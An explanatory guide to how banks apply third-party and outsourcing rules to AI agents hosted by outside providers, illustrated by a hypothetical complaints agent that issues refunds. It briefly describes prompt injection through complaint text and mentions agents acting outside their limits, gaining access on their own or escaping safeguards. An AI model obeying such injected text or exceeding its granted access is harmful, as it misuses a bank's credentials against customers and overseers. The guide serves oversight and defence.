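# Supervising AI agents that act on your systems from a provider's infrastructure

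## How a provider-hosted agent works, and why outsourcing rules are applied to it

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and using software tools. It combines a language model, which is a program that produces text in response to text, with ordinary software that carries out any actions specified in that text and feeds the results back to the model. A firm can run an agent itself or rent one from a provider that runs it on its own computers. A rented agent, called a provider-hosted agent, works on the firm's systems from outside, using access the firm has granted.

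Banks have bought services from outside providers for decades, and their supervisors have long had expectations about how they should do it, usually under the heading of outsourcing or third-party risk. Those expectations are now the main framework for hosted agents too. Knowing how a hosted agent carries out a task helps explain why they are applied to it and where they fit poorly.

A hypothetical bank in the European Union uses a provider-hosted agent to settle 2,000 payment complaints a day, around the clock, or one every 43 seconds on average. The agent makes three tool calls per case, or 6,000 a day. Each tool call is a request to another system, such as reading a record or issuing a refund. The agent may refund up to €500 per case without a person's approval. If every case ended in the largest permitted refund, the bank would pay out €1 million a day without an employee reviewing any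 of it.

### One complaint, step by step

Suppose an end customer, meaning a client of the bank, writes that a card payment of €120 went through twice.

Somebody configures the agent before the complaint arrives. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the documentation for a hosted service in beta, describes this as choosing a model, writing standing instructions and listing the tools the agent may use. OpenAI's Agents API works in much the same way, since the customer names the model and can list the allowed tools for each connection. The customer therefore picks the model version, but only from the models the provider offers. According to Anthropic's *Managed Agents*, a set of notes for developers, every change to the configuration creates a new version of it. Sessions already running keep the old version, and new sessions use the latest unless the customer pins a particular one.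 If a bank does not pin a version, an edit applies to complaints that arrive even a minute later.

The bank's complaints system then assigns the task by sending a message that opens a session, which is one run of the agent on one job. Everything so far has happened on the bank's computers, but the provider's service now starts a workspace, or sandbox, on the provider's machines. The sandbox is a closed-off environment in which the agent can read files and run commands. In AgentCore, the rival service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, each session gets its own small virtual machine and shares no files with any other, according to AWS's *Security and access controls*. The isolation protects the bank from the provider's other customers, but the complaint, with any personal data it contains, is still on a machine the bank does not administer.

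The provider's software sends the model the instructions, the list of tools and the complaint. The model returns a structured request, in effect "read complaint 48213". The model has no connection to the bank, so the surrounding software, which developers call the harness, has to turn that text into a real request, which requires an access key.

That key is the delegated credential, a token that lets the agent act in the bank's systems. The bank issues it and usually stores it in a "vault" on the provider's side. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains how the service uses it. For many connections, the workspace holds only a placeholder, and the service swaps in the real credential as the request leaves. For tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to other software, an intermediary server run by Anthropic fetches the credential from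 the vault and attaches it to the request. OpenAI uses a similar placeholder. This design is meant to keep the key away from an agent that somebody has manipulated, for example through a complaint containing text written to pass for an instruction, a trick known as prompt injection. An agent that never holds the key cannot leak it, though an attacker may still get the agent to use it.

The bank and the provider therefore share control of the credential. The bank decides what the token gives access to and can cancel it. The provider stores the token, presents it and, if the bank has supplied what renewal requires, renews it when it expires. OpenAI warns that deleting a stored credential neither revokes the original token nor stops a running session. To be sure of cutting off access, a bank has to revoke the token in its own systems.

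The bank's computers now receive the request, check the token, return the complaint and log the access. The provider's software adds the complaint to the conversation and runs the model again. The second tool call fetches the payment record, which contains two debits of €120 a few seconds apart. The third issues the refund. The model runs once more and writes a closing note, and the session ends.

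The agent's actions are recorded in two places. The bank's logs show that a certain token was used to read two records and pay out €120. The provider's history contains the instructions, the model's output, and each tool call and its result. Anthropic stores this history on its own servers, lets the customer fetch it in full and keeps it until the customer deletes it. Anyone who wants to know why the agent paid will need the provider's copy or one the bank saved earlier. AWS's sample permissions let the service write logs into the customer's own account, so the bank would already hold those logs.

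This assumes that the bank holds the account with the hosting service. It may instead buy a finished complaints agent that a specialist vendor has built on one of these services. The vendor then pins the versions, fills the vault and can delete the history, and the bank gets only what its contract with the vendor provides. Anthropic, OpenAI or AWS becomes an nth party, a supplier further down the vendor's chain with which the bank has no contract for this service. A change of settings can add another supplier to the chain. AWS's service accepts settings for OpenAI's and Google's models as well as those on Amazon's own platform, and AWS cautions that a caller who can change certain fields can redirect the work to a different model, region or provider.

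### Arrangements that look similar

Some hosted services let the customer keep the workspace. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced self-hosted sandboxes, in which the agent's tools run on infrastructure the customer controls, and "tunnels" that connect the agent to private systems without exposing them to the public internet. Files can then stay inside the bank, and the bank's network rules and audit logging apply to what the tools do. The bank can also run the intermediary that inserts credentials into outgoing requests, so that it keeps those credentials itself. But Anthropic still runs the agent loop, the software that decides when to run the model and what to show it, so the text the model reads still leaves the bank.

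Anthropic's documentation should be clearer about how much of that text stays on its servers. According to the overview, the company's rule about stored transcripts also applies to self-hosted sandboxes, but according to the page on vaults, self-hosted agents are not excluded from "zero data retention", an option under which the provider keeps no copy. A bank that cares about this should have the answer written into its contract.

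A firm can go further and run the agent itself. Anthropic sells access to its models alone for customers who prefer to build their own loop and tool execution. The bank then holds the credential, runs the tools and writes the full record. The provider is still a third party, but it supplies only the model's responses and never accesses the bank's systems. If the bank instead downloads an openly available model and runs it on its own machines, no outside company takes part in handling the case. To have this control, the bank must build and maintain everything the hosted service would have supplied.

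The personal agent of an end customer is a different matter, although from the bank's side of the login screen it can look much the same. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report, described large US banks detecting outside agents in customers' accounts. Generally the customer had given the agent permission and a password, which most banks' terms forbid. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking such agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Most banks had authorised, or were moving towards, read-only access, with which an agent can see an account but not act on it. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to tell an authorised agent from one that had gained access by itself. (A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms.)

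Here the bank has no contract with the agent's provider, so it has no right to audit the provider, receive its incident reports or fetch its records. The bank can use its terms of service, technical defences and any official channel it opens for such agents. Akoya's *Your customers' AI agents are coming* (2026) argues for the official channel, through which a bank can see who is asking for which data and when the customer's consent expires. Akoya sells that kind of channel, but it draws a fair contrast with sharing a password.

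| | Provider-hosted agent | Hosted agent, workspace at the firm | Agent the firm runs itself | End customer's personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer running the agent loop | Provider's | Provider's | Firm's | End customer's or their provider's |
| Computer running the tools | Provider's workspace, then the firm's systems | Firm's | Firm's | End customer's or their provider's |
| Credential | Firm issues, provider stores | Firm issues, either may store | Firm issues and stores | End customer's own login |
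| Model version | Account holder chooses from the provider's list | Account holder chooses from the provider's list | Firm chooses, from a list if it rents the model | End customer or their provider chooses |
| Record of the agent's steps | Provider stores, account holder can fetch | Provider stores the conversation, firm logs the tools | Firm stores | Out of the firm's reach |
| Firm's contract with the provider | Yes | Yes | Only for a rented model | None |

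### Handing over the work but not the responsibility

Under outsourcing rules, a firm remains responsible for work it hires others to do. A bank that hires a call centre to handle complaints, for example, still owes its customers correct answers. If the call centre gets them wrong, the customers and the supervisor will come to the bank, which cannot defend itself by blaming the call centre.

The current international statement of this idea is the Basel Committee's *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025). The Committee, where bank supervisors from the major economies agree common standards, addresses these twelve principles to large, internationally active banks and their supervisors. The principles are guidance, which EU and national rulebooks turn into duties. The Committee holds that using a third party should not reduce a bank's responsibility to its customers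 and supervisors or hinder supervision.

Most of what outsourcing rules require follows from that sentence. A bank that must answer for work it cannot see needs performance reports and prompt notice of incidents. To avoid relying on the provider's word, it also needs the right to inspect the provider's premises, systems and records, and its supervisor may need the same right. If the provider proves unfit, the bank needs to be able to end the arrangement without cutting off service to its customers. The Committee lists all of these among the terms that banks should consider for their contracts. For critical services, those whose failure could significantly impair the bank's viability, critical operations or legal compliance, it extends the information and audit rights to the nth parties that are essential to the service.

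The Committee's definition of a third-party service provider covers anyone who performs a service, activity, function, process or task directly for a bank, whether or not the arrangement counts as "outsourcing". The predecessor document, from 2005, covered only outsourcing. The Committee widened the scope because digitalisation had made banks dependent on outsiders for things they had never done themselves. Settling complaints is plainly a task performed for the bank, so the definition covers a hosted agent that does it. It does not cover an end customer's personal agent, which performs no task for the bank.

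Other rules could also have applied to agents, such as those banks follow to manage the risk of statistical models, since an agent has a model at its core. But the OCC, the US supervisor of national banks, excluded generative and agentic AI from its updated model-risk guidance in April 2026 as "novel and rapidly evolving". Third-party rules have the advantage of applying whenever an outside company does the work, whatever technology it uses.

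Cloud companies often publish lists that divide duties between themselves and their customers, an arrangement they call "shared responsibility". In AWS's list for its agent service, AWS handles hardware isolation, operating system patching, and the service's own code and availability. The customer handles access controls, the security of the commands the agent runs, and preventing prompt injection. A bank can use such a list to see which jobs it must do itself, but the Basel Committee holds the bank's board of directors ultimately responsible however the duties are divided.

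### The life cycle of an arrangement

The Committee organises its expectations by the stages through which an arrangement passes, and asks banks to scale the effort to the risk.

The bank starts with a risk assessment of the service, before it has chosen a provider. For the complaints agent, it would ask what data the agent will see, how long the bank could manage without the agent, how easily the bank could find a substitute, and whether the service is critical. The bank then carries out due diligence on a particular provider, examining its technical ability, its finances, its control over its own suppliers, and how it proposes to share responsibility for matters such as access management.

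The contract sets out the rights and duties. When the service starts, the bank enters it in its register, the list of third-party arrangements that supervisors can ask to see, and makes sure the provider understands the bank's policies and systems. The bank then monitors performance, incidents and the provider's controls for as long as the arrangement lasts. The Committee wants a fresh assessment whenever something major changes, including when the provider introduces new technology. A new model behind the same complaints agent would clearly qualify.

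The Committee expects banks to prepare for both planned and sudden termination. It wants them to consider issues including how to preserve audit trails, handle and destroy data, and revoke system access. These steps matter for a hosted agent because the provider holds the fuller account of several hundred thousand decisions a year and may have a working key to the refund system.

The stages do not run strictly in order. If the agent refunds the wrong customers in its third month, the bank should use what it learns to update its risk assessment and its view of the provider.

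### Where the fit is imperfect

A bank can often check what an ordinary supplier delivers, such as bank cards from a printer or computing capacity from a data centre, before relying on it. The complaints agent delivers its service by acting inside the bank with the bank's authority. When it calls the refund tool, the customer receives a refund from the bank, and there is no intermediate product for anyone to inspect.

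Outside IT contractors have long held accounts in banks' systems, but those accounts belonged to people. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a deployment of agents that did identity checks for a consumer credit product. The institution's access system was designed for human employees with defined job duties, and it had no procedure for limiting an account to one agent's narrow task. The agents were given general-purpose accounts with far more permissions than they needed, and access reviews later found permissions that no job role could justify. The team also had logs of the agents' tool calls but could not trace them to the cases they belonged to, a problem found by internal audit and not by adversarial testing. This is one deployment, described by the people who built it, and the agents were not necessarily hosted by an outside provider. Still,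 a provider's agent would need an account in the same kind of access system, and its actions would be harder to trace because another company would hold part of the record.

A second difficulty is that much of third-party risk management concerns interruption, but an agent can do damage while the service is running normally. The Committee defines a critical service by what its "failure or disruption" would do, and asks banks to set a tolerance for disruption, meaning the longest or most severe interruption they can bear. In *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, an opinion piece for American Banker, Galletti (2026) argues that an agent may take an unexpected action in pursuit of its assigned goal, that the resulting weakness may be hard to spot at the time, and that the problem compounds as the agent continues. Suppose the complaints agent begins to misread a refund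 rule at six in the evening. By eight the next morning, it will have closed nearly 1,200 cases and could have paid out as much as €580,000, all while performing well on the contract's measures of availability and response time.

The provider may not vouch for the agent's conduct either. AWS states that its service checks the structure of incoming requests but does not inspect the meaning of prompts or enforce constraints on the agent's behaviour. An audit could find no faults in AWS's infrastructure and still give the bank little evidence that its refunds are right.

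In one respect, though, the bank is better placed than with an ordinary supplier, because every consequential step the agent takes passes through the bank's own systems. The bank can limit what the token gives access to, refuse refunds above a set amount, keep its own log of each call and cancel the token without asking anybody, whereas it would have to contact an outside card printer to stop a problem there. Outsourcing rules do call for access controls, but they were written mainly to let a bank see what happens on a supplier's premises, and with a hosted agent some of the best controls are in the bank's own systems.

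### What supervisors were asking in October 2026

By the autumn of 2026, supervisors had begun asking banks about these issues. Reuters reported on 13 October that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced AI (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). Their questions included whether banks deployed Chinese-developed technology, used agents in cyber defence, and could control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Reuters attributed all of this to unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

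CFi.CN's *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary from the same day, gives a fuller list of the US regulators' questions. The regulators reportedly asked whether banks had set clear limits on what their AI systems may do, how banks monitored and approved the systems' actions, whether they could audit the trail of decisions, whether they could shut an autonomous system down quickly, and how far they depended on outside technology providers. According to the summary, the regulators were mostly gathering information and had issued no new binding rules. The summary seems to be second-hand, so its details deserve some caution.

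That fits Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), which reported in June that regulators were asking about data access, governance and the risks from outside vendors. Sources then expected the authorities to keep to broad principles for the time being, because detailed guidance could soon be out of date. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had said in May that banks were relying on their existing risk-management frameworks, and that "we should assess whether our supervisory guidance is fit for the future". In late November, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported that some banks, without waiting for regulators, were tightening controls on their own agents to keep them from acting outside their limits.

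## Deciding which rules apply and how critical the arrangement is

US regulators put questions to banks in the autumn of 2026 without issuing a new rulebook, so a bank that wants to use a hosted agent has to work out which existing texts apply. It can ask whether the agent is a third-party service, whether it is an information and communication technology (ICT) service, whether it supports something critical, and whether separate rules for models or AI systems also apply. For an EU bank, the first two answers determine which rulebook governs the contract, and the third determines how much effort the bank must put into it.

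### The main texts and how far they bind

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how financial firms manage technology risk, including risk from technology suppliers. As an EU regulation, it binds banks directly. Most other third-party services fall under guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common standards for bank supervision. Its new guidelines, EBA/GL/2026/09, replace a 2019 set that covered only outsourcing, whether of ICT or other services. EBA guidelines are less binding than a regulation, but banks and national supervisors must make every effort to comply, and a supervisor that does not intend to comply must explain why.

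Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) says banks will have two years to adapt existing contracts that support critical or important functions. But the guidelines will apply to any arrangement that a bank enters into, reviews or amends from the application date. The EBA did not specify that date when it published the guidelines.

The US relies on guidance that the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued together in 2023. It covers all third-party relationships, according to regreport.info's *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies* (2023). The guidance creates no legal duties, but examiners use it when they judge whether a bank operates safely and soundly. It may soon change. OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists proposed third-party guidance, published for comment on 11 September, and an extension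 of the comment period on 13 November. The 2023 text stands until the agencies adopt a final version.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI in October 2026. It has also proposed replacing its outsourcing guidelines with a set for all third-party services, but two notices with baseline outsourcing requirements for banks would remain in effect (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Canada's supervisor, OSFI, addresses agents directly in *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but presents its advice as sound practices under existing guidelines.

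| Text | What it covers | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee principles | All third-party services to large, internationally active banks | Guidance for banks and supervisors | Final since December 2025 |
| DORA | ICT services to EU financial firms | Binding law | In application since January 2025 |
| EBA/GL/2026/09 | Non-ICT services to EU banks, payment firms and some investment firms | Guidelines, "comply or explain" | Final since 18 September 2026, published without an application date |
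| US interagency guidance | All third-party relationships of banks | Guidance | In place since 2023, new guidance proposed |
| MAS third-party proposals | All third-party services to financial firms | Guidelines, once final | Consultation closed 20 April 2026 |
| MAS AI guidelines | Financial firms' use of AI | Guidelines | Issued 7 October 2026, apply from October 2027 |
| OSFI bulletin | Technology, cyber and resilience risks of generative and agentic AI | Sound practices under existing guidelines | Published July 2026 |

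### Is the agent a third-party service?

A hosted agent nearly always counts as a third-party service. This includes an agent run by a technology company in the bank's own group, because the Basel Committee counts such a company as a third-party service provider and warns banks not to treat it as inherently less risky. The Committee excludes financial transactions between banks and their customers or counterparties from third-party arrangements, but it includes back-office work that supports those transactions, such as settling complaints about them.

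The EBA's list of exclusions is longer. It covers services the law requires, such as the statutory audit, as well as market information services, global payment network infrastructure and immaterial services. Suppose a card network offers banks an agent that handles disputed card payments. The network's infrastructure falls outside the guidelines, but the agent is a separate product, and the bank should not assume the exclusion extends to it.

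### Is it an ICT service?

The example bank should apply DORA, which defines ICT services broadly, as digital and data services that a supplier provides through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. A hosted agent fits that definition because the bank is paying for continuous use of software on another company's computers. The argument for applying the EBA's guidelines instead is that the agent settles complaints, which is customer service. The EBA's 2025 draft gave customer services as an example of what its guidelines would cover, according to Linklaters' *EBA to extend its outsourcing guidelines to cover all third party risks*, and a call centre that settles complaints would come under them. But the DORA definition depends on how the supplier delivers the service, so the agent can produce the same result as a call centre and still come under DORA.

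The harder case is a contractor that once supplied people and now supplies agents. If a person needs 15 minutes for each complaint, 2,000 complaints a day take 500 hours of work, which requires about 100 full-time employees over a seven-day week. Suppose a contractor has provided those 100 people for years, under a contract that the bank has always classified as non-ICT.

First, the contractor gives its staff an AI tool that drafts replies. People still decide each case and issue each refund, so this remains a non-ICT service. The bank should find out who supplies the tool, because Morrison Foerster reports that the register must now include ICT subcontractors that effectively underpin a non-ICT service supporting a critical or important function.

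A year later, the contractor lets agents settle the cases and keeps five employees to check samples. The contract, the price per case and the output are unchanged, and nobody at the bank has bought any software. The bank must now decide whether DORA applies. Morrison Foerster expects firms to struggle with services that mix ICT and other elements, since they must judge whether the ICT part is enough for DORA to apply alongside the guidelines. DLA Piper (2026) lists the definition of ICT services among respondents' main concerns in the EBA's consultation. PayTechLaw's *From Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements* called separating ICT services from other services practically unmanageable, saying that the draft's examples were almost all hybrids and that banks alone would be responsible for classifying services correctly.

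One workable test, which is in neither text, is to ask what would happen if the contractor switched off its agents. In the first year, the staff would write their own replies and the work would slow down. In the second year, five people could settle only about 140 of the day's 2,000 cases, or 7%, so the service would effectively stop. That is a strong sign that the bank is now buying an ICT service.

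If so, the bank cannot use the EBA's two-year transition, which belongs to the other rulebook. DORA already applies, and the old staffing contract probably lacks many of the terms it requires. Linklaters notes that regulated financial services are by definition not ICT services under DORA, so a licensed payment company might argue that its service is exempt. But settling another bank's complaints would not normally need a licence, so few contractors could rely on this. Where doubt remains, the bank should treat the service as ICT and record why. This may create some unnecessary paperwork, but wrongly treating the service as non-ICT could leave the bank in breach of binding law.

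### Does it support something critical?

DORA uses the term "critical or important function". Like the Basel Committee's definition of a critical service, it covers functions whose disruption would seriously harm the bank. It also covers functions whose "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would materially impair the bank's compliance with its licence or with financial services law. The word "defective" matters for agents because it covers an agent that keeps running but gives wrong answers.

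The Committee wants banks to document the method and result of this assessment. Money is not the deciding factor for the complaints agent. Even the worst case of €1 million a day would not threaten a large bank before somebody noticed, and payments would continue if the agent stopped.

A failure could, however, put the bank in breach of the law. The EU's second Payment Services Directive normally gives a bank 15 business days to answer a payment complaint. If the customer never authorised the payment, the bank generally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. If the agent stopped for a week, 14,000 complaints would be waiting, some of them already overdue. The bank no longer has the 100 employees it would need to handle each day's new complaints by hand. If the agent misread a refund rule for a week, it could give up to 14,000 wrong answers, many of which might breach the bank's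 duties to its customers. The bank should therefore classify the service as critical. It might set its tolerance for disruption at one business day for reports of unauthorised payments and five for everything else.

A small bank with 20 complaints a day could reasonably decide that the same agent is not critical, because one employee could handle all the complaints in five hours. The bank should still be careful about what the agent can do. In a framework for bank examiners published in November, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by potential consequences, how much agency the bank hands over and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. It says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The Basel Committee also suggests that banks consider applying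 its stricter expectations to arrangements that are risky but not critical.

Banks can also miss a critical dependence by assessing agents one at a time. If the same provider's agents settle complaints, change addresses and replace lost cards, the bank may be able to cope with losing any one of them but not all of them at once. The Committee wants banks to treat arrangements with that combined effect as critical.

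### Do separate rules for models or AI systems apply?

In the US, the obvious starting point is the guidance on model risk, which tells banks how to validate and monitor the models behind decisions such as lending. Federal banking agencies replaced it in April 2026 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains the changes. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The agencies consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and say that failure to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism.

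A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance, but banks must still govern these systems, using their broader risk management to choose suitable controls. A bank therefore has detailed guidance for the statistical model that scores a payment for fraud, but not for the agent that reads the score and issues a refund. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concluded that the agencies had left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. Even without the footnote, the complaints agent might have fallen outside the guidance because it produces decisions and letters rather than quantitative estimates.

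OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), which announced the new guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Nearly eight months later, no such request appears by title among the OCC's bulletins up to 2 December. The OCC has instead published the November framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*. "Super Intelligence" is its new name for AI, following an executive order in October.

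The framework partly fills the gap, since the OCC considers it most applicable to generative and agentic systems. Its sixteen components include permitted use, human oversight and vendor risk. The OCC tells examiners to address AI's contribution to existing risk categories, such as operational or compliance risk, and the framework adds no new category. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group has also published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so this playbook could reach many more banks than the OCC's. In Canada, OSFI has instead, from the start, referred banks that use generative and agentic AI to its ordinary guideline on model risk.

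For the bank in the example, the separate rules come from the EU's AI Act, which never mentions agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents still meet every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. The rules an agent must comply with depend on its domain, its actions and whose rights they affect. A customer-service agent that issues refunds triggers the Act's transparency duties, so customers should be told that they are dealing with AI, and data-protection law applies because the agent reads personal data. It becomes a high-risk system, with much heavier duties, if the bank integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. The complaints agent is not part of either kind of decision. But if the bank later let it waive overdraft charges according to a customer's creditworthiness, the bank would have to reconsider whether the agent is high-risk.

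An agent's refusals can also create legal risk, because data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. A customer wrongly denied €500 may have a legal claim.

The Act regulates the model and the agent built on it separately, and Nannini and colleagues stress that different companies may be responsible for each. If the bank buys a finished agent, the vendor is normally the "provider" under the Act and the bank is the "deployer", or user. A bank that assembles its own agent on a hosting service may be both, and would then take on the provider's duties too.

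### Finding agents that suppliers have switched on

A bank can only classify the agents it knows about. Suppliers increasingly sell software as an online service that they update continuously, so they can add an agent under an existing contract without the bank buying one. *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), a report by the Consumer Bankers Association and three other US trade groups, describes banks with hundreds or thousands of vendors, many of which depend on subcontractors that change often and with little notice.

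OSFI recommends requiring third parties to disclose whether and how they use AI to deliver their services. A disclosure clause will be more useful if it requires notice before an agent gains access to the bank's systems or data, or takes over a task from people. Even then, the bank relies on the supplier to be candid and to know what its own suppliers have changed.

So the bank should also check for itself. It can start with the suppliers in its register that can log in to its systems or receive customer data, which should cut thousands of names to a manageable number. It should ask them whether any software in the service chooses and carries out actions without a person's approval, whose model it uses, which account it works through and whether the bank can turn it off. These questions are more useful than asking whether they use AI, because almost all of them will say yes to that.

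The bank may be able to detect an agent from its own logs. An agent that settles a case every 43 seconds all night leaves a very different record from an employee who settles 28 in office hours. Other clues include connections from a cloud data centre instead of the supplier's office, and one account being used in several sessions at once. OSFI warns that shared or inherited credentials weaken accountability, and an agent using an employee's account is an example. Ordinary scripts can leave similar traces, so these clues justify a call to the supplier but do not prove much on their own.

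Paperwork can also help reveal an agent. Under EU data-protection law, a company that processes personal data for the bank needs the bank's authorisation to bring in another processor. If the bank has given a general authorisation, the company must still notify it of the change. A model developer's name on a supplier's updated list of processors may be the first written sign of an agent. An invoice that starts charging for each case resolved is another sign.

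When the bank finds one, it should suspend the agent's access if it can do without the agent, and work through the four questions before restoring it. If the bank can't do without the agent, it can at least cut the agent's permissions back to what it needs during the assessment.

### The register entry

The Basel Committee wants each register entry to record how critical the arrangement is, how easily the bank could replace the provider, and any backup provider. The entry should also record whether the bank shares confidential information, where the service and data are located, and the provider's legal entity identifier, a standard code for companies. The register should also include key nth parties, meaning those essential to delivering a critical service. DORA's own standard template covers much of the same information.

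The entry below assumes that the bank bought a finished agent from a specialist vendor, which uses another company's model and rents computers from a cloud host.

| Field | Entry for the complaints agent |
|---|---|
| Provider | The agent vendor, with its legal name and identifier |
| Service | Settles 2,000 payment complaints a day, around the clock |
| Classification | ICT service under DORA |
| Criticality | Critical, because a stoppage or systematic errors would breach duties on complaints and refunds |
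| Tolerance for disruption | One business day for unauthorised payments, five for other complaints |
| Substitutability | Difficult: about 100 employees to do the work by hand |
| Backup provider | None under contract |
| Data shared | Names, account and payment details, text of complaints |
| Location | Agent and stored transcripts in Ireland, model in Sweden |
| Key nth party: model developer | Supplies the model, reads the text of each complaint |
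| Key nth party: cloud host | Runs the agent's workspace, stores its transcripts |
| Access to bank systems | Delegated credential to read complaints and payment records and issue refunds, up to €500 without approval |
| Model version | The pinned version, with the date the bank accepted it |
| AI Act status | AI system, not high-risk; vendor is provider, bank is deployer |
| Reassess when | The model, tools, refund limit or a key nth party changes |

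The last four rows go beyond the Committee's list. Nannini and colleagues argue that a company supplying agents should begin its compliance work with a full inventory of each agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people affected. The same inventory helps a customer, because a supervisor who reads only "complaints software, critical" would not learn that the software can pay out money.

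Both nth parties are essential, because the agent stops if either the model or the cloud host stops. The bank should enter them in its register under their legal names rather than as "AI subcontractor", so that it can search for every other service that depends on the same model developer. The Basel Committee gives this shared dependence as an example of concentration risk.

### Do outsourcing rules fit agents?

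Some people think the existing rules are enough. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The case for this view is that a duty tied to consequences does not go out of date when the technology changes, and the Basel Committee made its principles technology-neutral for much the same reason. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, adds that banks must confront the risks even while regulators consider definitive guidance impractical.

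Others want rules written for agents. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general have asked Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance. The best argument for such rules is that general duties leave practical questions open. The third-party rules don't specify whether €500 is a sensible limit for refunds made without approval, or how many cases a bank should test before accepting a new model. The methods behind those rules are also becoming harder to apply. The Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors point out that a check before launch is less informative when a model keeps changing, and that even a vendor acting in good faith may be unable to explain its system in the detail that examiners expect.

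The trade groups nevertheless mainly hold a third view, that supervisors already apply third-party guidance too heavily. They report that some examiners treat the 2023 guidance as a checklist, so banks feel they must put as much effort into trivial vendors as into vital ones. They blame incentives, saying that an examiner who asks for too much faces almost no consequences, while one who misses a serious risk may suffer professionally. Some participants in the discussions behind the report also found DORA and Singapore's rules too prescriptive. BPFI's *Response to EBA CP on the sound management of third party risk* (2025), from the Irish banking federation, asked the EBA for "much more proportionality".

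These groups have an obvious interest in lighter supervision, and their evidence is what participants said in private. But they do not want the guidance to be less detailed. Banks told them that the detail gives banks leverage over large technology companies, because a bank can point to the passage that requires it to ask for a document. One participant cited the exclusion of agents from the model-risk guidance as the kind of change that could weaken third-party risk management. Not everyone agrees that examiners are too tough. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to respond to the growing risks from AI by dropping recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

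The complaint about heavy-handedness is much less convincing for an agent that can pay out €1 million a day than for a supplier of office plants. The other two positions are closer than they look. Third-party rules deal well with who answers for the work, what the contract must contain and how the arrangement ends, and rewriting them for agents would gain little. They are weak on what an agent may do and how a bank should test it. Canada's bulletin shows how a supervisor can address this without new legislation. It recommends a unique identity for each agent, access that expires quickly and approval checkpoints for high-impact actions, all under guidelines that banks already follow. Such guidance is probably better than new legislation while the technology is changing so fast, provided that supervisors keep it up to date and check whether banks act on it.

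## Checking the provider: due diligence, certificates and audit rights

The example bank classified its complaints agent as an ICT service supporting a critical function, so DORA requires the bank to investigate the vendor before signing and to keep a right to inspect it afterwards. The vendor will probably answer the first questions with certificates. These are worth having, but most cover how a company runs its systems, and the bank also needs to know whether the agent refunds the right people.

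### What to find out before signing

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), a binding supplement to DORA, lists what a bank must assess before signing a contract, including the provider's expertise, finances, use of subcontractors and any storage of data outside the EU. The bank must also establish whether the provider consents to terms that make audits "effectively possible", including on site. A provider that refuses audits therefore fails the assessment while the bank can still choose another.

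DORA requires the contract to name the regions or countries where the provider performs the service and processes and stores data. The provider must also give notice before changing any of these locations. The bank's register lists the agent as running in Ireland and the model in Sweden. The entry doesn't show where the backups are or whether a support engineer on another continent can open a transcript stored in Ireland, so the bank should ask about both.

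The bank also needs a list of the roles at the vendor, the cloud host and the model developer with access to live workspaces or stored transcripts, since both contain customers' data. Staff may have good reasons to view this data, such as fixing a fault or investigating suspected misuse. The bank should find out who approves each kind of access and whether it leaves a log entry that the bank can read.

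The vendor should also map its supply chain. The model developer and the cloud host are easy to identify, but the chain may also include a company that collects error reports or a second model that checks the first model's answers. The bank should ask whether each supplier receives text from complaints and whether the agent would stop working without that supplier.

The Basel Committee wants contracts to address the risk that a provider mixes a bank's information with that of other clients. A service such as AWS's isolates sessions while they run, but the bank should also ask about what remains after a session ends, including transcripts, search indexes, the agent's memory of earlier cases and any data used to train models. An agent that learns from every customer's cases could pass details from one bank to another.

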